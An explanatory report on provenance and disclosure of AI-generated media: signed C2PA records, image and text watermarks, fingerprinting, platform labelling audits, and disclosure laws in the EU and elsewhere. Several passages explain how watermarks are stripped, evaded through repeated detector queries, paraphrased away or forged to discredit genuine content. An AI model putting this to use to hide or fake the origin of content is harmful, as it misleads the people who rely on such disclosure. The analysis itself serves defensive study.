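A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the record is true or that the scene is real. Adam Horshack demonstrated this by using a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid. A second tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

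*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes this case as part of an independent security analysis of C2PA. The researchers found that the specifications don't require checking tools to look for revoked certificates, and that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signature without detection. The signature also doesn't protect some parts of a file. The researchers changed the recorded location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. Certificates can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

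Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their findings matter less for ordinary disclosure of AI content, because someone who wants to hide that an image came from AI can delete the record rather than forge one. But a forged camera record is worse than no record, because it gives people a reason to believe the fake.

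A record's reliability also depends on where the software signed it. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) considers signing in a company's data centre much safer than signing on a personal computer, where the owner can alter the program that writes the record. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because users can make the software sign a false record or no record.

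An accurate record of AI editing can still mislead viewers. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine photograph, perhaps of police violence, and uses an AI tool to erase an insignificant detail. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image. If a platform reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated", the attacker can dismiss the whole photograph as fake. They recommend showing which area changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

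A missing record proves very little, because the image might come from an ordinary camera, an older AI tool or an open-weight model, or someone may have removed the record. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds no signal, the company therefore warns that one of its tools may still have processed the file. If people treated every unsigned image as suspect, they would also doubt genuine footage from witnesses whose phones don't sign anything.

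### How files lose their records, and how to recover them

A screenshot copies what is on the screen but not the metadata in the file. Converting an image to another format can also remove the metadata. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading an image remove it too. Someone who wants to deceive needs no technical skill to do any of this, and people also do it every day without meaning to deceive anyone.

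A watermark can help recover the record. The generator hides an identifying number in the image and stores a copy of the record online under that number. Software that detects the watermark can then use the number to retrieve the record. A watermark can also be useful without this link. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explained that the company was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images so that some signal would remain if the metadata disappeared.

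Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude if a provider used signed records, watermarks and fingerprints together. They listed 60 possible combinations of results, of which 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the provider had signed. In 16 of the 20, the file still had a valid record attached. In the other four, the record was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored record that matched the file. These are counts of possible results, so they don't show how often a watermark would recover a matching record in practice.

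Recovery gives high confidence only if the hash in the stored record matches the file exactly. It will match if a platform has removed the record from the file but left the image data unchanged. If the platform has compressed the image, or someone has taken a screenshot, the hash will differ even though the picture looks the same. The watermark then shows only that the picture probably derives from the signed one.

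Young and colleagues would generally keep such uncertain results from the public and offer them to forensic investigators. This caution makes sense for deciding whether a photograph is authentic, but it may be too strict for warning people about a fake. Someone looking at the flooded street would want to know that it probably came from an image generator, even if a platform has since compressed it. However, the genuine photograph with one erased detail could trigger the same warning.

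A watermark and a signed record can also contradict each other. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that if the record names a camera but the image contains an AI generator's watermark, a reviewer has reason to investigate.

### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also recognise its own output without adding anything to the file, through fingerprinting, which applies hash matching, the method behind StopNCII, to everything its model produces. A victim can use StopNCII only after finding the image, but a provider could add a fake to the hash list as soon as its model generates it.

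The exact hash in a signed record can't identify a compressed copy of an image, because any compression changes the hash. Providers instead use perceptual hashes, also called soft hashes, which change only slightly when the image does. A simple version shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Two images match if only a few of the 64 digits differ.

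The provider has to decide how many differences to allow. Suppose it has stored a billion images and accepts up to ten. If the hashes of unrelated images were random, the chance that any two would match is:

[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million

Here C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* digits differ. With a billion stored images, each unrelated photograph checked would match about ten of them by chance. If the provider allowed only five differences, about one unrelated photograph in 2,200 would produce a false match, but the system would miss more edited copies. Real images aren't random, and many have a bright sky above dark ground, so false matches would be more common than these estimates.

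Longer hashes reduce the errors but take more computing power and storage. Someone can still deliberately make subtle changes to an image to avoid a match or create a false one. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches. They consider fingerprinting useful for manual investigations but unsuitable for giving the public a confident answer.

Storing images for human review takes much more space than storing hashes alone. A billion 64-bit hashes take up eight gigabytes, but reviewers need to see the images, and a billion ten-kilobyte thumbnails would take up ten terabytes. Video needs far more hashes than still images, since one minute at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames.

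Logging means that the provider keeps the output itself. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) suggests that logging may suit text, while fingerprinting may be better for sound and images. A provider can search its log for a suspicious passage, but a short, common sentence may match by chance and a paraphrased one may not match.

A log can also help the police find out who made something, if the provider links each output to an account. Signed records and watermarks often can't do this. OpenAI's signals, for example, contain no details about the user or the prompt. For the victim of a fake nude, a log might be more useful than any label. But the log would also contain other people's medical questions and private letters, which a hacker or an intrusive government could misuse.

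The code makes fingerprinting and logging optional and doesn't accept them as a substitute for marking the content. Providers that use them may store only outputs, must give users control over what the provider logs and for how long, and must delete logged outputs once they have served their purpose. These are sensible protections for honest users, but they weaken logging as a defence against misuse. If users can switch logging off, someone planning a fraud will do so. And a log deleted after 30 days can't help trace an image that surfaces after six weeks.

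Someone with a suspicious image also has to know which company to ask. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to upload an image to each provider's checking system in turn. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found detectors for only six of the 13 companies it looked at, and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### Whether platforms keep and show the record

Most people won't upload a picture to a checking tool before they believe it, so disclosure depends heavily on what social media platforms do with the records. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms, using their default settings and a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator at the time. Reporters confirmed that the video had Content Credentials before they posted it, but all eight platforms removed this record. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which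 called the video "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video can't show how often each platform labels AI content, but it is good evidence that none of them routinely preserved the record.

In a larger test in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the generator in its own app.

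The test was repeated in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains many of the remaining failures. Google and OpenAI put the AI disclosure in a signed C2PA record, while Meta put it in an unsigned metadata tag.

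| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised Google's and OpenAI's signed records but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's records and Meta's tag but not Google's records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all OpenAI content but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's tag |
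| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Recognised Meta's tag on some images but did not appear to read signed records |

Pinterest missed Google's records because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard. This is a compatibility problem that companies could fix without new technology. IPTC recommends that every generator add both the signed record and the ordinary tag, so that a platform that reads only one can still label the image.

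The audits measured visible labels, so they may understate how much platforms use the records. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Both audits took place before new labelling rules in California and the EU were due to take effect, and platforms may have improved since.

However, the testers made their content with well-known companies' tools and did not try to hide its origin. Someone trying to deceive could use a generator that adds no marks, or take a screenshot before posting. Labelling rates for images meant to deceive are therefore probably lower than these audits found.

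## Watermarks and their detection

A provider watermarks a picture by adding a pattern of changes too small for people to notice, which software designed to find that pattern can detect later. Because the watermark is part of the picture itself, a screenshot copies it but not the picture's signed record. Providers can also watermark video, sound and text, although text has much less room for a hidden signal.

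### How an image watermark works

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google uses to mark its AI-generated pictures. It consists of two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and returns a slightly altered copy, and a decoder takes any picture and reports whether it contains the mark. Google trains the two together:

1. The encoder marks a training picture.
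2. The training program alters the marked picture as an ordinary user might, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating it. It does the same to unmarked pictures.
3. The decoder classifies each altered picture as marked or unmarked.
4. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping each marked picture close to its original.

In symbols, training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average of

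ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture, τ is a random alteration, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The function *d* measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Because training includes altered pictures, the encoder learns to use patterns that survive the alterations.

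Gowal and colleagues found that earlier research often left common alterations out of watermark tests, such as small rotations, mirroring and several kinds of noise. A watermark could therefore do well in a published test but disappear when someone flips the picture.

SynthID marks video in its pixels and sound in its frequencies. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's detector flags the segments of a recording that contain a mark. This could help identify a cloned sentence inserted into a genuine interview.

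### Quality, robustness, false alarms and payload

A stronger watermark is easier to detect in a damaged picture but also easier for people to see. Google's developers compared marked pictures with the originals and aimed for a mark so faint that they could pick out the marked picture only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Outside raters then looked for flaws without seeing the originals, as most viewers would. Black-and-white photographs, logos and pixel art were especially hard to mark invisibly, and a mark faint enough for a plain logo is also easier to destroy.

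The decoder gives each picture a score, and the developer sets the threshold for counting it as marked. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more marked pictures. Rijo reports Google's results at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000. SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, detected 99.72% of marked pictures under worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Google ran this test itself. The figures don't apply directly to its public detector, and Google gave no accuracy rates for that detector.

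A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 can still be too high. Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If every request concerned an unmarked picture, a threshold with that rate would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Google describes false alarms from its public detector as very rare, so it may use a stricter threshold.

A watermark can also contain a payload, a hidden number that might identify the model that made the picture. A longer payload makes the mark more fragile. Suppose a picture has room for 1,000 faint signals. If they all encode the same yes-or-no answer, the decoder can average out most of the noise. If they encode a 50-digit binary number, each digit gets only 20 signals, and its average is about seven times as noisy (√50). Google treats detecting the mark and reading the payload as separate problems, so the decoder may still find the mark when it can't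 read the number.

### Who uses SynthID

Google said in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content, and a year later that the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land. By October 2026 the total was 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These totals show that watermarking works at a very large scale, but not what share of AI-generated content is watermarked.

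Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that Google had opened its detector to the public on 7 October. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple's to follow. Previously, people had to use Gemini to check for Google's marks and OpenAI's website to check for OpenAI's. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, noted that OpenAI's tool could check still images and sound but not video.

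The shared detector makes checking easier, but it has gaps. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, as one of Google's SynthID partners, but when the detector later launched, its list didn't include the company. This matters to anyone checking a suspicious voice message. Users also have to upload the file, which may be difficult if it is an intimate image. Google deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint for 24 hours.

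In August, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. The invisible watermark remains, but viewers can't tell it is there until a person or a platform checks for it, so they now depend more on detection tools.

### Marking text with a green list

A picture still shows the same thing after one pixel changes slightly, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A text watermark therefore uses choices between words that would do equally well. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random, and the watermark influences that draw.

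*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published in 2023, introduced the green-list method:

1. The generator combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens, often half.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens and draws the next token.
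4. It makes a new division for the following token.

A word can be green in one sentence and red in the next, so readers see no pattern. Someone with the key can reconstruct every division from the text alone, without the model or the user's prompt, and count the green tokens. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the test score is:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected in unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the green-token count varies by chance. The table uses γ = 0.5 and texts in which 65% of the tokens are green.

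| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | *z* | Chance of a score this high in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.9 | About 1 in 35 |
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | Roughly 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 500 | 9.5 | Negligible |

The mark is equally strong in all three texts, but only the longer ones provide good evidence of it. A teacher who accused every student whose text scored 1.9 or more would wrongly accuse about 3% of those who wrote their own work. With a threshold of 4, the method wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000, but a text that is 65% green needs about 178 tokens to reach it. Even an entirely green text needs at least 16. The EU's code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens from marking, a limit close to the 178 tokens needed at 65% green.

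Even a long text can be hard to identify as watermarked if its words are predictable. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", almost any model will write "dog", whether that token is green or red. Suppose the generator multiplies the weight of green tokens by seven. If green and red tokens are equally likely initially, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to about 88%. But if one red token has a probability of 99.9%, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Computer code and factual statements are often predictable, so they are harder to watermark than stories.

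Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words had good alternatives. In the marked version, seven of the eight matched the key, compared with four in the unmarked version. Seven or more matches would happen by chance about once in 28 paragraphs, so even this strong pattern would be poor evidence against an individual writer.

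The formula also assumes that each token is an independent piece of evidence. If "of the" is a green pair under a given key, an author who uses it 40 times will get 40 green tokens from a single coincidence. A well-designed detector therefore counts repeated phrases only once. The United Nations University argues that false alarms on human writing are less likely than people might expect, because marked texts are a small fraction of what a model could write. That is right for long texts and a strict threshold, but it offers little assurance for short texts.

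### How SynthID's text method differs

The green-list method raises the probabilities of some words above those the model computed. SynthID's text method, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, picks each token through a small tournament among candidates and can leave the probabilities unchanged on average.

In a simplified version with one round, the model draws two candidates for the next token at random, using its normal probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The model picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. Across many keys, each token is as likely to gain from the scores as to lose, so it appears as often as it would without the watermark. To check a text, a detector calculates each token's score. The average should be about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text. The full method uses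 several rounds with different scores, which provides more evidence per token.

This method also depends on the next token being uncertain. If two tokens are equally likely, the average winning score in the one-round version is 0.625, and a detector would need about 256 such tokens to reach a *z* of 4. If one token has a probability of 99%, the average is only 0.505, and the detector would need over 160,000 tokens. More rounds reduce both token counts, but a nearly certain token still provides almost no evidence.

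Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID's method and describes DeepMind's quality tests. DeepMind marked some of Gemini's answers to real users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked answers. People who compared the two side by side also saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that most users wouldn't notice any drop in quality.

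Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's in 2026 to comply with EU law, and does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. OpenAI followed in October with a system called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that textGrain covers eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, while API customers anywhere can switch it on. A fraudster using the API can therefore leave it off.

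The public still has no text detector equivalent to Google's image detector. Anthropic's key can't identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company limits its text detector to selected organisations, including regulators, police, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

### How well text marks survive editing

A few edits won't remove the mark from a long text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and someone replaces 200 of them. If the green list depends on one preceding token, each replacement can affect at most two tokens, the new one and the one after it. At least 600 tokens remain green, which gives a *z* of at least about 6.3. The chance of a score that high in unmarked text is less than one in a billion. If fewer tokens were green to begin with, the same edits could leave a lower score.

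Rewriting the whole text weakens the watermark more. In earlier tests of the green-list approach, researchers had GPT-3.5 and specialised programs paraphrase marked passages. At 200 tokens, a randomly chosen paraphrased marked passage still scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one at least 85% of the time, but without paraphrasing, a strong mark would make this almost certain. Some of the signal survived, but not enough to support an accusation, because many unmarked passages would score higher than the weaker marked ones.

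OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024 but did not release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the mark survived minor paraphrasing but not translation or rewriting by another model, and that OpenAI called it "trivial" to bypass. OpenAI also worried that it could be unfair to non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of its new system for the EU again found that editing can weaken the mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

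Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes Claude's mark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person rewrote the text. But if a fraudster has a second AI model rewrite it, the victim receives a message written entirely by AI, without the first model's mark.

In a long document, unmarked text can also dilute the watermark signal. Suppose someone pastes 200 marked tokens, 130 of them green, into a human-written report, bringing its length to 2,000 tokens. The pasted passage has a *z* of 4.2 on its own, but the whole document has a *z* of only about 1.3. A detector can check each passage separately, but every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the detector needs a higher threshold.

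### Deliberate attacks and forged marks

A watermark survives everyday edits more easily than deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google protects SynthID mainly against attackers who have limited computing power and no access to its networks. The 99.72% detection rate therefore doesn't measure how well the mark would withstand a skilled attacker.

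A public detector helps such an attacker, who can alter a picture, check it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Google slows this down by setting daily limits and forbidding automated bulk checking. Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons objects that this excludes people without one, and would like Google to accept an ordinary email address. That would help honest users, but attackers could also get around the daily limits more easily by opening new accounts.

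An attacker might instead add a mark to genuine content. A politician could use a forged mark to dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated, and a company's rival could use one to make the company's model appear to have written something vile. One defence is to restrict who has the encoder, since anyone who has it can mark any picture. Each additional company that runs its own copy increases the risk of a leak.

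For text, a forger could collect a lot of marked writing and work out which words the key favours. This is easier if the green list depends on only one preceding token, because the same tokens recur often. Using several preceding tokens makes the watermark harder to forge but less resistant to editing, because changing one word also spoils the evidence from several words after it.

A watermark that survives small edits can also help forgers. If it survives five changed words in a long answer, it will survive a forger adding "not" to a sentence of medical advice. The detector would correctly report that the provider's model was involved, and a reader might blame the provider for the altered advice.

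A watermark can mislead even when nobody has forged it. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also has the mark, because Claude chose every word. If a newspaper used Claude to translate a politician's speech, the translation could test positive even though it accurately reported what the politician said. A detected mark is therefore good evidence that an AI tool processed the content, but very weak evidence about whether the content is true.

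### Why open-weight models are the hard case

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can mark everything the model produces, but the user of an open-weight model controls the software that runs it. SynthID marks a picture after the model has made it, and marks text while the software is choosing among the model's candidate words. Both steps are separate from the model's weights, so a user can leave them out and has no mark to remove.

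Google chose to keep its image watermark separate from the models that generate the images, so that one watermark can serve many models and Google can update it without retraining them. This is sensible for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but if a model's weights are public, anyone can download them and generate images without adding the watermark.

Researchers have therefore tried to build the mark into the weights. For images, a method called Stable Signature trains the last part of the generator so that every picture comes out marked, with no separate step for a user to skip. But the user can replace that part or train it further, which can remove the mark. For text, a developer can train a model on marked writing until it favours the same words without the key. Later fine-tuning on ordinary text can weaken the mark, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its records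 might remove it by accident.

A more durable approach makes small random changes to the model's weights, which slightly alter how often it uses particular words. Someone who knows the changes can look for their effect in the text. Cryptographers tested this on OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two open-weight models from Meta. In the strongest attack they considered, detection fell to 50% only once the text's quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

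The result is encouraging, but the models were small and old, and the proof that nobody can remove the mark assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of what good text looks like. Without this assumption, the attacker could ignore the marked model and train a new one. Today attackers don't need to train one, because they can download a capable unmarked model. A perfect watermark in every future open-weight model would not affect the copies people already have.

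If a developer trains a model, including an open-weight one, on a hosted model's watermarked text, the new model can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark. A provider could use this trace to show that a competitor had copied its model. However, it would need a lot of output from the competitor's model, and the result wouldn't help someone who has received one suspicious message.

### Detecting content that has no mark

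To identify unmarked content, people have to use classifiers that check for typical features of AI output. Anthropic mentions Pangram, a detector that checks text for habits of phrasing.

A classifier can work on text from any model, including an open-weight one whose user has left out the watermark. But it has no key, so its developer can't calculate the chance of a false alarm from a formula, as they could for a watermark detector, and has to measure it on samples of human writing. The result may not apply to other kinds of writing. A classifier tested on newspaper articles might wrongly flag legal contracts more often, because they use many stock phrases. It may also miss the output of a new model that writes differently.

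OpenAI's own classifier for detecting AI-written text was unreliable. Released in January 2023, it required at least 1,000 characters of text. By OpenAI's figures, it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it the same year because of both kinds of error, Digital Trends reported.

If a university had run this classifier on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, it would have correctly flagged 52 and wrongly flagged 72, so most of the accused students would have been innocent. These error rates are far too old to describe Pangram or any other current detector. But as with filters for harmful requests, even a much more accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if very few of the texts it checks come from AI.

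Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks, and say that even a reliable classifier wouldn't usually identify which system made the content. They develop watermarks, so they have an interest in the comparison, but their second point is hard to dispute. An investigator who wants a provider's logs needs to know which provider to ask, and a watermark can identify it. A classifier is more useful for deciding which of thousands of unmarked posts a person should examine first.

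## What the law requires on marking and labelling

Voluntary marks identify only the output of companies that choose to add them, so the EU, China, California, India and South Korea have made some form of disclosure compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers of AI systems.

### Marking by providers and labelling by deployers

The provider must mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable form, and people must be able to detect the mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, a provider that adds a watermark but offers no way to check for it doesn't comply. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, so a small company with a photo-editing app is responsible for marking the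 app's pictures even if another company trained the model. It can, however, rely on a mark that the other company's model adds.

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, changes that leave the meaning largely intact, or the output of systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. According to the guidelines' examples, spelling corrections, translations, red-eye removal and blurred faces don't need a mark, but summaries, face swaps and realistic imitations of a particular person's voice must be marked. Source code is exempt, as is some technical material that never leaves a company.

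Removing an object from a photograph requires a mark only if the removal changes the picture's meaning, a boundary that will be hard to apply in software. A provider could leave a genuine news picture unmarked after someone erased a trivial detail, but the editing tool would first have to assess how much the detail matters. A cautious provider will probably mark every removal.

Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system, must label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the disclosure without a special tool. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. An estate agent who published an invented photograph of a flooded high street would probably have to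 label it, even without meaning to deceive anyone. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label. Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil them.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a quick skim won't qualify as review. The reviewer needs relevant expertise and the power to change or reject the text.

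### Dates, fines and supervision

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Newer systems had to comply from launch, and deployers got no extra time. Nobody has to go back and mark content made before 2 August, but text written earlier needs a label if a deployer publishes it after that date.

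The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible if one company provides both the model and the system built on it. According to Ropes & Gray, it is also responsible if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Anyone can file a complaint.

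Many countries were slow to prepare. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August.

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content has applied to older systems for only a few days, since the grace period ended on 2 December, so it is too early to tell how strict the authorities will be. When the period ended, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) cited the opening of Poland's authority on 28 October as a practical step in enforcement. It reported that the EU's technical standards for marking were still unfinished, and did not mention any fines being imposed.

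### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but doesn't specify how. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out practical steps for meeting these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but supervisors will mainly check whether signatories have followed it. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods meet the law, and can expect more questions.

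Signatories to the code add signed metadata and a hidden watermark to images, video, sound and documents such as PDFs. Free text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens needs neither. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the limit with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The limit is about 150 words, and many fraudulent text messages are shorter, so a provider can follow the code fully and still leave them unmarked.

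Each signatory must also offer a free detector. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access. Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic has done, while the results remain unreliable. If a company closes, it must give its detector to the authorities so they can still check older content.

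The code sets an ambitious standard for robustness, under which marks should survive screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and text marks should also survive paraphrasing and translation there and back. Current text watermarks often fail the last two tests, but the code requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. It sets no maximum error rate, and providers use their own benchmarks to test their marks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply even if one company's mark is much easier to remove than the other's.

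By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that someone with a suspicious picture doesn't have to try every company's tool. They can do this in several ways:

- adopt a common standard for sending a query to the right detector
- put a publicly readable signpost in the content that says which detector to use
- share one detector, which any other signatory can join
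- use another method that works about as well.

Google's detector, which already recognises several companies' marks, resembles the shared option, but it would qualify only if other signatories could join. A signpost would be convenient for honest users, but attackers could also use it to learn which watermark to remove, and the code requires safeguards against such misuse.

The code also sets out how deployers should design and place visible labels. The main element of a label is the letters "AI". The EU provides three free icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content and a basic one that can link to more detail. In user tests, icons with an added word such as "modified" were more noticeable and clearer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Deployers can use their own label if it meets the same specifications.

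People must be able to notice the label without clicking anything. A deployer would not meet this requirement by relying on the disclosure that YouTube put in an expandable description in the Washington Post's test. A video needs a label at the start, after any advertising break and, where possible, at regular intervals. Repeating the label helps viewers who join late and makes it more likely to appear in a short clip that someone copies. A sound recording needs a spoken disclaimer at the start.

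### Who signed and who didn't

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the provider section but not the deployer one. Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs, which both release open-weight models, also signed as providers.

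The list of signatories doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Several of these companies make popular image, video or voice generators. xAI's absence is particularly notable because Grok produced so many sexualised images of real people. But a company can mark its output without signing, and Adobe, Apple and ElevenLabs have joined industry marking schemes. Article 50 also applies to non-signatories that offer their systems in the EU.

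Google criticised the rules on the day it announced that it would sign. Massin, its head of relations with EU institutions, wrote that more regulatory complexity could harm competitiveness while the technology is still developing, and that overlapping labels could confuse people. The concern about confusion has some merit, because deployers can design their own labels and platforms may add others. But providers' marks are invisible, and deployers have to label only deepfakes and some public-interest text, so the law itself shouldn't lead to an excessive number of visible labels online.

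### China, California, India and South Korea

The other four jurisdictions divide marking and labelling duties differently. The table describes the rules as adopted or last amended in China (March 2025), California (October 2025) and India (February 2026), and as they took effect in South Korea (January 2026).

| Place | Who must act | Content covered | Visible or hidden | What platforms must do |
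|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers and deployers | Images, video, sound and text for marks; deepfakes and some text for labels | Hidden marks and visible labels | Nothing under Article 50 if they only distribute content |
| China | AI services, platforms, app stores and users who post | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Both | Check for hidden marks and add visible labels |
| California | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; later, large platforms, model hosts and camera makers | Images, video and sound | Hidden mark; visible one at the user's choice | From 2027, detect, show and keep origin data |
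| India | Services for making or sharing synthetic content | Realistic images, video and sound | Both | Large ones ask uploaders, check their answers and label |
| South Korea | Businesses that provide AI products or services | Output of generative AI, with stricter rules for deepfakes | Either, but deepfakes need a clear notice | Nothing if they only distribute content |

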